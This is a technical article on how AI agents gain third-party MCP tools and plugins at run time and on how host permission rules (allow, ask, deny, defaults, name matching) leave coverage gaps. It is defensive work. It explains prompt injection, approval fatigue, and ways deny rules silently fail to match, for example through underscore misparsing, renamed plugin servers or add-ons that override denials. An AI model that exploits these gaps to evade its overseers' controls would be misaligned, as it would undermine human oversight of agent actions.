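# Policy coverage gaps when AI agents load third-party tools and plugins at run time

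## How agents obtain tools and how rules govern them

An AI agent is a language model that acts by calling tools, together with the program that runs it. A tool is a function that the model can request by name, for example to read a file, query a database or send an email. Some tools come with the agent. Others come from servers, plugins and marketplaces that other people run, and an agent can gain these while it is in use. The people responsible for an agent limit it with rules. Each rule pairs a condition on tool calls with a decision to allow the call, ask a person first, or deny it. They write these rules for the tools they know about at the time. A coverage gap is a call that goes through even though no rule meant for it was applied.

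Many agents obtain outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets applications list and call the tools that servers offer. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, introduced it in 2024 (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). The current version of the specification is numbered 2026-07-28, after its release date. According to the project's own release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026), its main software development kits are downloaded close to half a billion times a month, and the TypeScript and Python kits have each passed a billion downloads in total. Automated software builds download the same package many times, so these figures indicate heavy use but not how many people or servers use the protocol.

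### One tool call from registration to result

The host is the application that runs the agent, such as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Inside the host, a separate client connects to each server, which is either a local program or a remote service. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) makes the host responsible for controlling connections, enforcing security policies and obtaining the user's consent. The host also keeps the full conversation, and each server receives only the context it needs. The protocol prescribes no format for rules, so each host has its own.

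Someone registers a server by adding it to the host's configuration. According to Anthropic's documentation, a developer does this in Claude Code by recording the server's web address or the command that starts it. The entry can apply to one project, to all of that developer's projects, or to everyone who works on a shared repository, through a file that the team keeps with its code. Claude Code asks for approval before it uses a server from the shared file, but normally only in interactive sessions. Scripted runs load these servers without asking, because nobody is there to respond. The person running the agent may therefore never have looked at a registered server.

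The client then sends the server a `tools/list` request, and the server answers with a definition for each tool. The definition below adapts the weather example in Model Context Protocol's *Tools*, with an annotation added:

```json
{
  "name": "get_weather",
  "description": "Return current conditions for a place",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "location": { "type": "string" }
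    },
    "required": ["location"]
  },
  "annotations": { "readOnlyHint": true }
}
```

All of this text comes from the server. The `name` identifies the tool in calls, and hosts match rules against a longer string that combines the server's name and the tool's name. The model uses the `description`, which is written in prose, to judge when the tool is useful. The `inputSchema` lists the tool's arguments, here one required string called `location`. Annotations describe the tool's behaviour, and the Model Context Protocol specification requires clients to treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. A definition may also include a display title, icons and a schema for the tool's output.

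The host places the tool definitions in the model's context, which is the text the model works from. By default, Claude Code gives the model only the tools' names at first, and the model searches for the full definitions as needed. The specification describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can select a tool on its own based on the user's request and the surrounding context. For example, if a user asks about the weather in New York, the model produces a request for `get_weather` with `location` set to "New York".

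The model requests a tool by producing its name and some arguments, and the host checks the request against its rules before anything runs. If the rules permit it, the client sends the server a `tools/call` message with the same name and arguments. The server does the work and returns a result, such as a line giving the temperature and cloud cover, which the host adds to the model's context. The server can also reply that it needs more input, such as a username, and the client then repeats the call with the answer attached. The specification recommends that a person always be able to deny a call and that hosts show the arguments before sending them. It uses "should" for both, so a host is free to run calls unattended.

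The 2026-07-28 revision of the Model Context Protocol removed the opening handshake and the sessions that earlier versions could keep between client and server, according to the protocol's changelog. Each request now carries its own protocol version and the client's capabilities. Requests over HTTP must also repeat the method and the tool name in their headers, so gateways, the intermediaries that check each request against rules, can read them without parsing the whole message. Servers reject a request whose headers and body disagree, according to the announcement of the release candidate (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

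### How the set of tools changes during use

A server may change its list of tools over time. Under the specification, the list must not differ between connections, but it may differ depending on the credentials sent with the request, so two employees can receive different tools from the same server. An administrator who reviews the list under one account may therefore miss tools that another account receives.

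When its tool list changes, a server that supports change notifications should send `list_changed` to every client that has opened a stream for them. Claude Code then fetches the new list without the user having to reconnect the server. If the stream closes within ten seconds of opening, Claude Code reopens it up to three times and then stops for that connection. Until a stream reopens or the user reconnects, the agent uses the last list it fetched.

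A stored list can also expire. *TTL for List Results* (McCaffrey, 2026) proposed a field called `ttlMs`, which the 2026-07-28 revision requires in every tool list. It gives the number of milliseconds, counted from the list's arrival, for which a client may reuse the list. With a value of 300,000, a client that needs the list two minutes later uses its stored copy, and one that needs it after five minutes fetches it again. The client checks freshness only when it next needs the list, so expiry alone does not trigger a fetch. A change notification makes the list stale even if time remains.

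The lifetime is an estimate, and a server may change its tools before it expires. *Caching hints*, part of the documentation for Model Context Protocol's official Python SDK, lets the client decide whether to honour the value, and the SDK sends zero unless a server's developer sets something else. A server could set a very long lifetime and so keep clients on stale data, but McCaffrey judges this danger minimal because clients can ignore the hint. For anyone writing rules, a fresh list matters at least as much as a stale one, because each fetch can bring in a tool that did not exist when a person last read the list.

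Agents can also obtain tools through plugins, which are installable bundles that may contain servers, skills, settings and hooks (commands the host runs at fixed points, such as just before a tool call). When a user enables a plugin, Claude Code automatically starts its servers and offers their tools alongside those the user registered individually. Installing one plugin can therefore register several servers.

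A skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. It can change how the model uses its existing tools without adding new ones. Claude Code can load skills during a session. According to Anthropic, the command that adds a subdirectory of the current project loads that subdirectory's skills without prompting the user. Another command moves the session to a different directory and applies that directory's permission rules, servers, plugins and skills in the same step. If the user has not worked in that directory before, a trust prompt appears first.

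Finally, the agent can add a server by itself. *Dynamic MCP*, from the software company Docker, describes a gateway that offers the model a small set of management tools. The model uses `mcp-find` to search a catalogue of servers and `mcp-add` to add one for the current session only, without a restart or manual configuration. Docker labels the feature experimental but turns it on by default for clients that connect to its toolkit. Docker builds and signs every server in the catalogue and runs each in an isolated container, which limits the harm a badly chosen server could do. Docker's own agent software offers a similar arrangement for developers who want the agent to decide at run time which outside services it needs.

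Two more of the gateway's tools affect how rules apply. `mcp-exec` runs any tool in the session by name, so the call that leaves the host is named `mcp-exec` and carries the other tool's name as an argument. `code-mode` lets the agent write a short program that combines several servers' tools and register it as a new tool under a name it chooses. An administrator could not have listed that tool in advance, because it does not exist until the agent creates it. Docker considers code mode not yet reliable enough for general use.

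### Allow, ask and deny

In Claude Code, an allow rule lets a matching call run without approval, an ask rule prompts the user, and a deny rule blocks the call. Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first one that matches. A rule's specificity does not change this order. If a deny rule covers every command of Amazon's `aws` program, an allow rule for the single command `aws s3 ls` has no effect. A deny rule in either the user's or the project's settings also overrides an allow rule in the other.

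Google's *Policy engine* documents a different order for Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent. Each rule has a priority from 0 to 999, and each source of rules has a base number: 1 for the defaults that ship with the program, 2 for extensions, 4 for the user and 5 for an administrator. (Number 3 belongs to project-level rules, which Google has disabled for now.) The engine computes

final priority = base + priority / 1000

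and applies the matching rule with the highest result. An administrator's rule therefore always outranks a user's, whatever priority the user assigns. Within one level the outcome depends on the numbers alone.

Suppose one rule denies every tool on a server named `tickets` and another allows that server's `search` tool. Claude Code applies the denial, so `search` never runs. In Gemini CLI, if a user gives the denial priority 100 and the permission priority 200, their final priorities are 4.100 and 4.200, and `search` runs. An organisation that copies a policy from one host to the other can therefore reverse its effect without changing the tools it names.

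Installed software can also affect which calls are allowed. Gemini CLI ranks an extension's policies above the shipped defaults and below the user's. In Claude Code, a hook that approves a call cannot override a deny rule. However, a mod, another kind of add-on, can approve a call that a deny rule refuses if the machine has no centrally managed settings and the session does not use a Team or Enterprise login.

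Some calls match no rule at all, and a newly arrived tool is an obvious source of them. What happens then is the default decision. TanStack, which publishes open-source libraries for developers, lets the author of a policy choose among all three outcomes and uses "ask" if the author chooses none. ai-tool-guard's *Policy Engine*, the documentation of a small library, gives "allow" as the verdict when nothing matches. In Claude Code the answer depends on the permission mode, a setting that Anthropic documents separately:

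| Host or library | Setting | A call that no rule settles |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Manual | The host prompts the user before most edits, shell commands and network access |
| Claude Code | Auto | A second model, the classifier, reviews most such actions |
| Claude Code | `dontAsk` | The host denies a call that would otherwise need a prompt |
| Claude Code | `bypassPermissions` | The call runs, with a few exceptions |
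| TanStack | Default omitted | The call waits for approval |
| ai-tool-guard | Standard | The call runs |

Interactive Claude Code sessions in a terminal or in the VS Code editor now start in Auto mode by default, so for many users a model instead of a person decides the calls that their rules leave open. Scripted runs start in Manual mode, and in these runs Claude Code denies any call that needs approval unless an allow rule, a hook or the developer's own code approves it. Gemini CLI likewise turns "ask" into "deny" when it has no user to prompt. The same rules can therefore be stricter in an unattended run than in an interactive session. Google's documentation also shows how to set a default for all outside tools, using a low-priority rule that matches every tool from every MCP server and has Gemini CLI ask the user.

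### Rules that the host enforces and instructions to the model

A user can also tell the model not to do something, either in conversation or in a standing file of guidance that the host loads into the context. Such an instruction affects which call the model requests, while a rule affects what the host does with the request, whether or not the model has followed its instructions. Anthropic makes this distinction in its documentation for Claude Code, where guidance in a prompt or a project file shapes what the model attempts but does not change the permissions.

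Some rules also take effect before the model calls a tool. A Claude Code rule that denies a whole tool removes the tool's definition from the model's context. A rule that denies only some uses leaves the definition in place and blocks matching calls when the model makes them. Gemini CLI also withholds a tool from the model when a rule denies it regardless of arguments.

The difference matters most because of prompt injection, in which someone places text in material that a model reads, such as a web page, a file or a tool's result, so that the model follows it as if it were the user's instruction. This works because instructions and data reach the model as one body of text, and models cannot reliably tell them apart.

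Anthropic warns that servers which fetch outside content can expose users to prompt injection. The model reads an injected instruction as text in the same context as the user's instruction, and may follow the injected one instead. A deny rule that matches the resulting call still blocks it, because the host applies the rule outside the model. If no rule matches, the default decision applies, and in auto mode a separate classifier model makes that decision. Anthropic designed the classifier to block, among other things, actions that appear to follow from hostile content, but states that auto mode does not guarantee safety.

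## What it means for a policy to cover every tool

A policy is the full set of rules that a host applies to an agent, together with its default decision. Its coverage is the share of the agent's tools that someone has written a rule for. Because the set of tools can change during use, coverage has to refer to a particular moment. Let U(t) be the set of tools the agent can call at time t, and let M(t) be the tools in that set that match a rule whose author had them in mind. Then

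coverage(t) = |M(t)| / |U(t)|

where the bars stand for the number of tools in each set.

Suppose an agent has 40 tools and its policy has rules for 38 of them, so coverage is 38/40, or 95%. One of the servers then releases an update that adds ten tools. Nobody has edited the policy, so M(t) still holds 38 tools, but U(t) now holds 50. Coverage drops to 38/50, or 76%, and the number of tools without a rule rises from two to twelve.

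Servers do add tools in this way. *SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) compared 565 pairs of successive releases from 39 public server packages and counted 907 new tools, about 1.6 per release. The packages were official reference servers and some of the most downloaded third-party ones, so the figure is not an estimate for servers in general. It may also be due largely to a few releases that added many tools at once.

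The ratio counts every tool equally. A policy that misses twelve weather tools has lower coverage than one that misses a single tool for deleting customer records, but it is probably safer. A list of the tools without a rule is more useful to an administrator than the ratio.

For a rule to cover a tool, the rule's author must also have had that tool in mind. If any match counted, Google's catch-all rule for MCP tools would keep coverage at 100% no matter what the servers added. A rule for a whole server therefore covers the tools its author looked at, but not those added later.

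Software testers use "policy coverage" in another sense. *On-line tracing of XACML-based policy coverage criteria* (2018) describes ways to measure how thoroughly a set of test requests exercises the rules in a policy. In the example above, tests could exercise every rule and score 100% even though twelve tools have no rule.

### What happens to a tool without a rule

The default decision determines what the twelve tools in the example can do:

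| Default | The twelve tools | Who judges the call |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | Every call runs | Nobody |
| Ask | Each call waits for a person | The person at the prompt |
| Deny | No call runs until someone writes a rule | Nobody |

Coverage is 76% in all three cases, but the number of gaps differs because only a call that goes through counts as a gap. Under default allow, every call to the twelve uncovered tools is a gap. Under default deny, there are no gaps. Under default ask, the gaps are the calls that a person approves.

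Existing software takes each of these approaches. The library ai-tool-guard allows unmatched calls. The monitor described in *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) rejects unknown tools. The prototype in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) prompts the user when a rule is missing. *AgentBouncer* (2026) has a language model decide, based on whether the action is safe and necessary for the task. The system reuses the answer for the rest of the run, and the model can extend an approval from one resource to everything under the same parent.

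A default gives every call an answer, even if nobody has considered the tool. In XACML, a standard language for access policies, a request to which no rule applies gets the result "NotApplicable" instead of "Permit" or "Deny", as *An automated model-based test oracle for access control systems* (2018) explains. The software still has to allow or refuse the request, but an administrator can see that no rule applied. A host that records only "allowed" loses that information.

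Many users probably rely mostly on the default for protection. The security company UpGuard (2026) collected 18,470 Claude Code settings files that developers had published on GitHub, and only 1.1% contained any deny rule. Developers do not normally publish these files, so the sample may be unusual, and some may keep their deny rules in other settings files.

### Four kinds of gap

The simplest gap is a tool that no rule matches, such as the ten new tools in the example. Anyone who compares the list of tools with the list of rules will find it.

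A rule can also match a tool its author didn't intend. In Gemini CLI, one pattern can match a given tool name on every server. Suppose an administrator uses such a pattern to allow `search`, meaning to permit searches of the company's document index. If someone later registers a server whose `search` tool sends queries to an outside firm, the rule allows that tool too.

In other cases the rule matches the right tool, but the tool has changed. Ameur and colleagues give the example of `execute_command`, a tool on the Desktop Commander server. In version 0.1.34 the tool accepted a command and a time limit. Version 0.1.35 added an argument for choosing the shell, the program that interprets the command. A rule that restricts commands by assuming a particular shell still matches the tool, but it no longer determines what can run.

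Finally, the agent may produce an effect in a way that no rule covers. A policy might deny a tool for deleting files but allow a general-purpose command that can also delete them. UpGuard found that 29% of the settings files allowed `find`, a file-search program that can also run other programs.

A check that compares only names will detect tools that have no matching rule. It will miss cases where a rule matches the wrong thing, a tool has changed, or the agent takes another route, because each tool involved still appears to have a rule.

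Coverage also does not depend on whether a rule is correct or whether the host enforces it. If an administrator reviews a tool that exports customer records and allows it by mistake, the tool is covered but the rule is wrong. If the administrator denies the tool and a bug lets the call through, the rule is right but enforcement has failed. *Agenra* (2026) presents a monitor whose core functions carry machine-checked proofs, which are strong evidence that it enforces its policy correctly. But the monitor cannot enforce a requirement that nobody wrote into the policy. It can also apply a lookup rule correctly and still get the wrong address if an attacker controls the directory that holds the addresses.

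### The reference monitor and complete mediation

Computer scientists worked on the same problem in the 1970s. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, even though one of them might be hostile. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported an expert panel's recommendations. Their central idea was the reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use another program, a piece of data or a device against a list of what the first program may do.

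Anderson drew this list as a table, with a row for each user or program, a column for each thing it might use, and the permitted actions in the cells. For AI agents, the rows would be agents and the columns tools. When a server update adds ten tools, the table gains ten empty columns, and the default decision determines how the host treats an empty cell.

Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism that does the checking:

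- It must be tamper-proof, because an attacker who can alter it can defeat every check.
- It must always run. If the system suspends the checks for some programs, those programs become part of the security mechanism and must be tamper-proof and testable themselves.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, since otherwise they cannot know that it works in every case.

Honeywell's GCOS III operating system failed these requirements. It suspended its memory checks while supervisor code ran, and the system and its supporting software had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many to test completely. By the same standard, an add-on that can approve a call despite a deny rule, such as the Claude Code mods described earlier, is part of the host's security mechanism.

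The requirement that the monitor always run concerns enforcement. A monitor can check every call and still find no entry in the table for a new tool. Anderson's concept also depends on the system reliably identifying its users. An agent's host has a similar problem identifying the server it has connected to.

Saltzer and Schroeder proposed eight design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), including complete mediation and fail-safe defaults. Levchenko reproduces their account in *Principles* (2017), written for a university computer security course. Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. This requires a foolproof way to identify the source of each request. Saltzer and Schroeder were sceptical of reusing the result of an earlier check to save time, because the system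 must update that result whenever someone's authority changes.

When a user answers a prompt with "always allow", the host stores the result of a check in this way. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They concluded that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue, and that a permission system should not treat them as a stable preference. They also distinguished what an agent has permission to do from what the user intended, and a stored approval records only the permission.

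### The argument for denying by default

The principle of fail-safe defaults is that access should depend on explicit permission, so that anything nobody has permitted stays closed. Saltzer and Schroeder credited the idea to E. Glaser, who suggested it in 1965 and later chaired Anderson's panel. Applied to tools, their argument runs as follows:

1. In a large system, some tools will not receive proper consideration.
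2. The default decides what happens to those tools.
3. A mistake in a list of permissions usually causes a refusal, which people notice quickly.
4. A mistake in a list of prohibitions usually lets something through, and nobody may notice in normal use.
5. An unnoticed access is worse than a noticed refusal.
6. The default should therefore be to deny.

Much of the argument depends on the comparison of harms in step 5, which Saltzer and Schroeder largely assume. The comparison is convincing for a tool that sends money or deletes records. Refusing a call to a tool that looks up the weather, however, may well do more harm than letting the call go unnoticed. Still, caution is reasonable because whoever sets the default does not know which sort of tool a server will add next.

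The argument also assumes that people respond to a refusal by examining the tool and writing a narrow rule, but they may prefer to stop the interruptions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 62% of users had used the mode that bypasses permissions or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started in the bypass mode.

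### Approval fatigue

Many hosts ask the user for approval instead of refusing outright. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) found that 15 of 21 production agent systems asked for approval while the agent was running. The main objection is approval fatigue, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes as people no longer paying close attention to what they approve.

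Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic acknowledges that most of these requests are probably safe, so the approval rate alone proves little. The company also ran a more direct test with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the test software replaced one prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

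The decline is consistent with fatigue, but most testers approved the command even early on, so fatigue cannot fully explain it. The testers also worked in a test environment and had no project of their own to protect. Anthropic published the results to support making auto mode the default in Claude Code. The auto-mode classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 people who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The most common type, at 36%, was actions that use the internet, external services or connected tools, which would include most newly added MCP tools. Respondents who reviewed code carefully were not significantly more careful about approvals. Those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents approved actions without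 close review more often than those who did not. The results are self-reported, and the sample does not represent developers as a whole.

Prompts can also be hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 incident reports. In 80 of them the user had allowed actions to run without a prompt, and in 31 the prompt did not make clear what the action would do to the user's files. For example, a request to run a script may look routine even though the script could contain any commands.

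Yan's experiment suggests that reducing the number of prompts may not be enough. In the experiment, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned tasks. People who decided on every action approved 40.3% of the out-of-task requests. Another group first wrote standing rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money. They saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but approved 66.8% of the out-of-task requests that reached them.

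The two groups are not perfectly comparable, because people in the second group saw only the requests their own rules sent to them, and Yan added participants to that group after the initial random assignment. Some approvals may also have been sensible. Among the 34 people who decided on every action, 30 let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, but only 7 let it post publicly that they were travelling.

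A defender of default deny can reply that all this evidence concerns asking users for approval. A host that denies unmatched tools does not prompt anyone at the moment of the call, and an administrator can review each new tool once, before anyone depends on it. In the earlier example, that means twelve reviews, whereas default ask would produce 60 prompts a day if the agent called each tool five times a day. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see but only 3% of individual permission requests, which is some evidence that people give larger decisions more thought. However, they may reject a plan because it is poor, not because it is dangerous.

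The reply works only if someone does the reviewing. Yan's participants put off most decisions by choosing "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. Stricter arrangements also need upkeep. Anthropic points out that in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what tools can reach, someone has to configure each new capability.

Default deny suits an organisation with an administrator who has the time and authority to review new tools. Without one, refusals may lead users to grant broad permissions, and a model that reviews each call could be a better fallback than a tired user. But Wang and colleagues warn that an attacker who can manipulate the agent through prompt injection may be able to do the same to the reviewing model.

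### Copilot Studio's "Allow all" switch

In Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building agents, one setting affects which tools an agent can use. Microsoft's *Add tools and resources from a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server* explains that when someone adds a server to an agent, all of its tools start on, as does a switch labelled "Allow all". Turning off "Allow all" gives each tool its own switch, and any tool the server adds after that starts off.

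Microsoft's Copilot Studio automatically adds each tool that an MCP server publishes, and updates or removes it when the server does. When Microsoft announced MCP support, it said this gives the people who build agents less to maintain and reduces the risk of errors from outdated tools.

Suppose a builder reviews and approves all 40 tools on a server and leaves "Allow all" on. If the server then adds ten tools, the agent can call 50, of which the builder has reviewed 40, and coverage falls to 80%. If the builder had turned off "Allow all" and left the 40 individual switches on, the new tools would have arrived disabled and coverage would have stayed at 100%. Turning off "Allow all" is therefore useful even to a builder who wants every current tool, although Microsoft's instructions present it as a way to remove tools that the agent does not need.

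Turning it off does not stop updates to the 40 tools already in use, which also arrive automatically. An organisation can add further control through its data policies for the connectors that link Copilot Studio to outside services, because these policies also govern MCP servers and their tools.

A builder whose colleagues run the server may leave "Allow all" on deliberately, because they trust whatever those colleagues publish and want new tools without delay. Another builder may never have noticed the switch, so an administrator who finds it on cannot tell whether anyone decided to trust the server's future tools.

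## How rules match tool names, and how matching fails

Hosts match their rules against the qualified tool name, a string that combines a server's name with a tool's name. They need the server's name because the Model Context Protocol recommends unique tool names only within a single server, so two servers may each offer a tool called `search`. The protocol's specification advises hosts to tell such tools apart.

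Each host builds this string in its own way. Claude Code joins the parts with two underscores and Gemini CLI with one, as Google's *MCP servers with Gemini CLI* explains. According to easingthemes' *MCP Tool Naming*, a tip sheet for developers, GitHub's Copilot CLI and the VS Code editor use a slash. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, uses a colon in its list of allowed tools. A `search` tool on a server called `tickets` therefore has four different names:

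| Host | Name that a rule must match |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | `mcp__tickets__search` |
| Gemini CLI | `mcp_tickets_search` |
| Copilot CLI and VS Code | `tickets/search` |
| Cursor | `tickets:search` |

If an administrator copies a rule from one of these hosts to another without rewriting the tool name, the rule will probably match nothing. easingthemes advises people who write agent templates for both Claude Code and Copilot to list each tool in both formats, because a name in the wrong format fails without an error.

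### Why a joined name can be ambiguous

Model Context Protocol allows letters, digits, underscores, hyphens and dots in tool names. If a host uses one of these characters as its separator, the joined name may not show where the server's name ends. Suppose the host writes `mcp_`, then the server's name, an underscore and the tool's name:

- server `a` with tool `b_c` gives `mcp_a_b_c`
- server `a_b` with tool `c` gives `mcp_a_b_c`

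If only one of these tools exists, the host may attribute it to the wrong server. If both exist, they have the same name, so the host cannot distinguish them by splitting the string.

Every underscore after the prefix is a possible boundary, so a name with three of them has three possible readings. The name `mcp_my_server_my_tool` could mean:

| Server | Tool |
|---|---|
| `my` | `server_my_tool` |
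| `my_server` | `my_tool` |
| `my_server_my` | `tool` |

A double underscore makes a clash less likely but still possible. Server `a` with tool `b__c` and server `a__b` with tool `c` both give `mcp__a__b__c`. A single underscore at the edge of a name can also cause a clash. Server `a_` with tool `b` and server `a` with tool `_b` both give `mcp__a___b`.

A one-character separator is safe if it never occurs in server names, because the first occurrence is then the boundary, or if it never occurs in tool names, because the last occurrence is. A slash or a colon is therefore better than an underscore, since the specification's list of characters for tool names contains neither. However, that list is only a recommendation, and an earlier Model Context Protocol naming proposal allowed slashes, with `user-profile/update` as an example of a valid tool name. On a server called `crm`, that tool becomes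 `crm/user-profile/update`, and a host that splits at the last slash would look for a server called `crm/user-profile`.

### Gemini CLI and the first underscore

Gemini CLI's policy parser splits a qualified name at the first underscore after `mcp_`, so it reads `mcp_my_server_my_tool` as the tool `server_my_tool` on a server called `my`. Google tells users not to put underscores in server names and warns that wildcard rules and security policies can otherwise "fail silently".

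Suppose an administrator denies every tool on `my_server`. When the model calls `my_tool`, the parser attributes the call to `my`, so the denial can fail to match. Gemini CLI then applies the next rule that does match. If the user has chosen `yolo` mode, which approves all tools, the call runs. Conversely, if the user has allowed every tool on a trusted server called `my`, that permission can extend to the tools on `my_server`.

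Google's advice works because, if no server name contains an underscore, the first underscore is always the boundary, however many the tool's name contains. But it helps only if the person naming the server has read it, and underscores are common in server names. GitHub contributor bisma-nawaz gives `github_copilot` and `google_workspace` as examples.

The same contributor proposed that the parser accept an optional list of servers known to the host and choose the longest server name that matches the start of the string. With `my_server` on the list, the parser would correctly read `mcp_my_server_my_tool` as `my_tool` on `my_server`. The proposal was still open in June 2026. Google had probably not adopted it by August, when its documentation still described the split at the first underscore.

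The longest match can still be wrong when servers named `my` and `my_server` are both present. If `my` offers a tool called `server_my_tool`, its qualified name is also `mcp_my_server_my_tool`, and the parser would attribute it to `my_server`. A rule denying everything on `my` would then miss the tool, and a rule allowing everything on `my_server` would permit it.

The parser could also read the same name differently during a session. While `my` is the only server, the parser attributes `server_my_tool` correctly. If a plugin then registers `my_server`, the parser starts attributing the same tool to the new server, although nobody has changed a rule or the tool. The list is optional, so the parser would presumably still split names at the first underscore when called without it.

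Google also recommends that policy authors name the server in a separate field, `mcpName`. A rule with `my-server` in `mcpName` and `my_tool` in `toolName` makes the boundary between the two names clear. But the host must also identify which server a call belongs to, and Google notes that Gemini CLI can combine the two fields internally into one qualified name. Google repeats its warning about underscores beside its advice to use `mcpName`. The field is an improvement, but hyphens are still safer than underscores in server names.

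Gemini CLI's tool registry already records which server each qualified name came from, so looking up a name there would be more reliable than guessing the server by splitting the name.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex CLI, had a related fault. Vaughan (2026) explains in *MCP Tool Namespace Unification* that earlier versions registered tools in two ways. Tools available from the start had separate fields for the server and the tool, but tools that the model found by searching could arrive with a joined name, such as `github__create_issue`. This inconsistency caused some calls to fail silently. Version 0.121.0 uses separate fields for both kinds of tool.

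### One server with several names in Claude Code

In Claude Code, a server's qualified name depends partly on how the server reached the session. Anthropic documents one form for a server that a user configures, another for a server from a plugin, and a third for a connector from the claude.ai website. For a server called `tickets` and a plugin called `support`, the names would be:

| Source of the server | Name of its `search` tool |
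|---|---|
| The user's configuration | `mcp__tickets__search` |
| The `support` plugin | `mcp__plugin_support_tickets__search` |
| A claude.ai connector | `mcp__claude_ai_tickets__search` |

If a user denies `mcp__tickets__*` and later installs the plugin, the rule doesn't cover the plugin's copy of the server. The rule matches only the name, even if the tools are identical and reach the same data. A broader denial such as `mcp__*tickets__*` should cover all three forms, because Claude Code accepts wildcards anywhere in the tool name of a deny rule.

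The plugin form also joins two names with a single underscore. If both names can contain underscores, plugin `support` with server `eu_tickets` would get the same prefix as plugin `support_eu` with server `tickets`.

Double underscores inside a server's name need special treatment. Anthropic uses the example of two servers called `reports` and `reports__v2`. The effect of a rule on the tools of `reports__v2` depends on whether the rule allows or restricts them:

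| Rule | As an allow rule | As a deny or ask rule |
|---|---|---|
| `mcp__reports` | Matches none of them | Matches all of them |
| `mcp__reports__v2` | Matches none of them | Matches all of them |
| `mcp__reports__v2__*` | Matches all of them | Matches all of them |

If the first two are allow rules, Claude Code applies them only to the server `reports`. If they are deny or ask rules, it also applies them to `reports__v2`. Anthropic gives the same instructions for a server whose name ends in an underscore. These are the only two cases in which the first double underscore may not be the boundary between the server name and the tool name.

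A user who wants to deny only `reports` must either rename one of the servers or write a rule for each tool on `reports`. Individual rules solve the naming problem but don't cover tools that the server adds later.

### Reading allow rules narrowly and deny rules broadly

Claude Code's treatment of `reports` follows a principle that can be stated generally. Suppose a name has several possible readings, each consisting of a server and a tool. The host can then decide as follows:

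- allow the call only if the allow rules cover every possible reading
- deny the call if a deny rule covers any possible reading

Under this policy, a misreading can cause an unnecessary prompt or refusal, but it cannot by itself grant access. Suppose a user allows everything on `my` and the host cannot tell whether a tool belongs to `my` or `my_server`. The host prompts the user instead of applying the permission. If the user had denied everything on `my`, the host would refuse the call. In both cases the user can notice and correct the problem, which is the advantage Saltzer and Schroeder claimed for denying by default.

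Claude Code applies the same asymmetry to wildcards. An allow rule may contain a wildcard only after the full name of a server, as in `mcp__github__get_*`. Claude Code skips an allow rule such as `mcp__*`, which would approve every tool on every server, including servers not yet registered. As a deny rule, `mcp__*` is valid and blocks all those tools.

Some rules also cover equivalent tools with different names. In Cowork, a type of session in Anthropic's desktop application, the model runs shell commands through a tool called `mcp__workspace__bash` instead of the built-in `Bash`. A rule that denies all use of `Bash` also blocks the Cowork tool, but a rule that allows `Bash` does not permit it. Anthropic has to maintain this correspondence by hand, so it does not extend to shell tools from outside servers.

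Reading a deny rule broadly can block a harmless server, and the user may respond by deleting the rule. Reading an allow rule narrowly has no effect if the default is to allow, as in the mode that bypasses permissions. A deny rule for `mcp__tickets__*` does not match the plugin's copy of that server under any reading, so reading deny rules broadly cannot close that gap.

### Replaced characters and shortened names

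Hosts often alter names before building the qualified form, partly because model APIs restrict tool names. Claude Code replaces characters such as dots and spaces in server names with underscores, so a rule for `my.server` must use `my_server`. Another server actually named `my_server` would have the same prefix.

Cursor has replaced characters in tool names. In the forum thread *Cursor incorrectly filters out MCP tool names containing dots (.) and hyphens*, its staff confirmed in 2026 that `act.click` became `act_click`. If a server had offered tools with both names, the replacement would have made the names identical. The staff also confirmed a bug in which Cursor did not accept dots when validating tool names, although the protocol permits them.

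Gemini CLI allows only letters, digits, underscores, hyphens, dots and colons in tool names, and replaces any other character with an underscore. It also shortens names of more than 63 characters by replacing the middle with dots. The protocol recommends a maximum of 128 characters for the tool's name alone, so a name can follow the recommendation and still be too long for Gemini CLI.

A server discussed in the Cursor forum thread *Google GWS CLI tool names too long?* shows how quickly a qualified name can use up the available characters. The server's name, `google_workspace`, has 16 characters, and its longest tool name has about 50. In Gemini CLI's format, the qualified name would have about 71 characters: 4 for `mcp_`, 16 for the server, 1 for the separator and 50 for the tool.

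Shortening can make two names identical. Suppose a host limited names to 16 characters by keeping the first six and the last seven, with three dots between them. Both `delete_draft_invoice` and `delete_final_invoice` would become `delete...invoice`, so a user who allowed the deletion of drafts might also have allowed the deletion of final invoices. Zuplo's *Gemini CLI*, a compatibility guide from a company that sells API gateways, identifies such clashes as the problem to watch for. It also notes that Gemini CLI, when it shortens a name, warns that the tool may need the user's approval.

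Some names cause an error instead. Google Cloud lists one that occurs in Gemini CLI when a server's name has more than 64 characters or contains characters that the model's API does not accept. This is inconvenient, but the user at least learns that the name is unsuitable.

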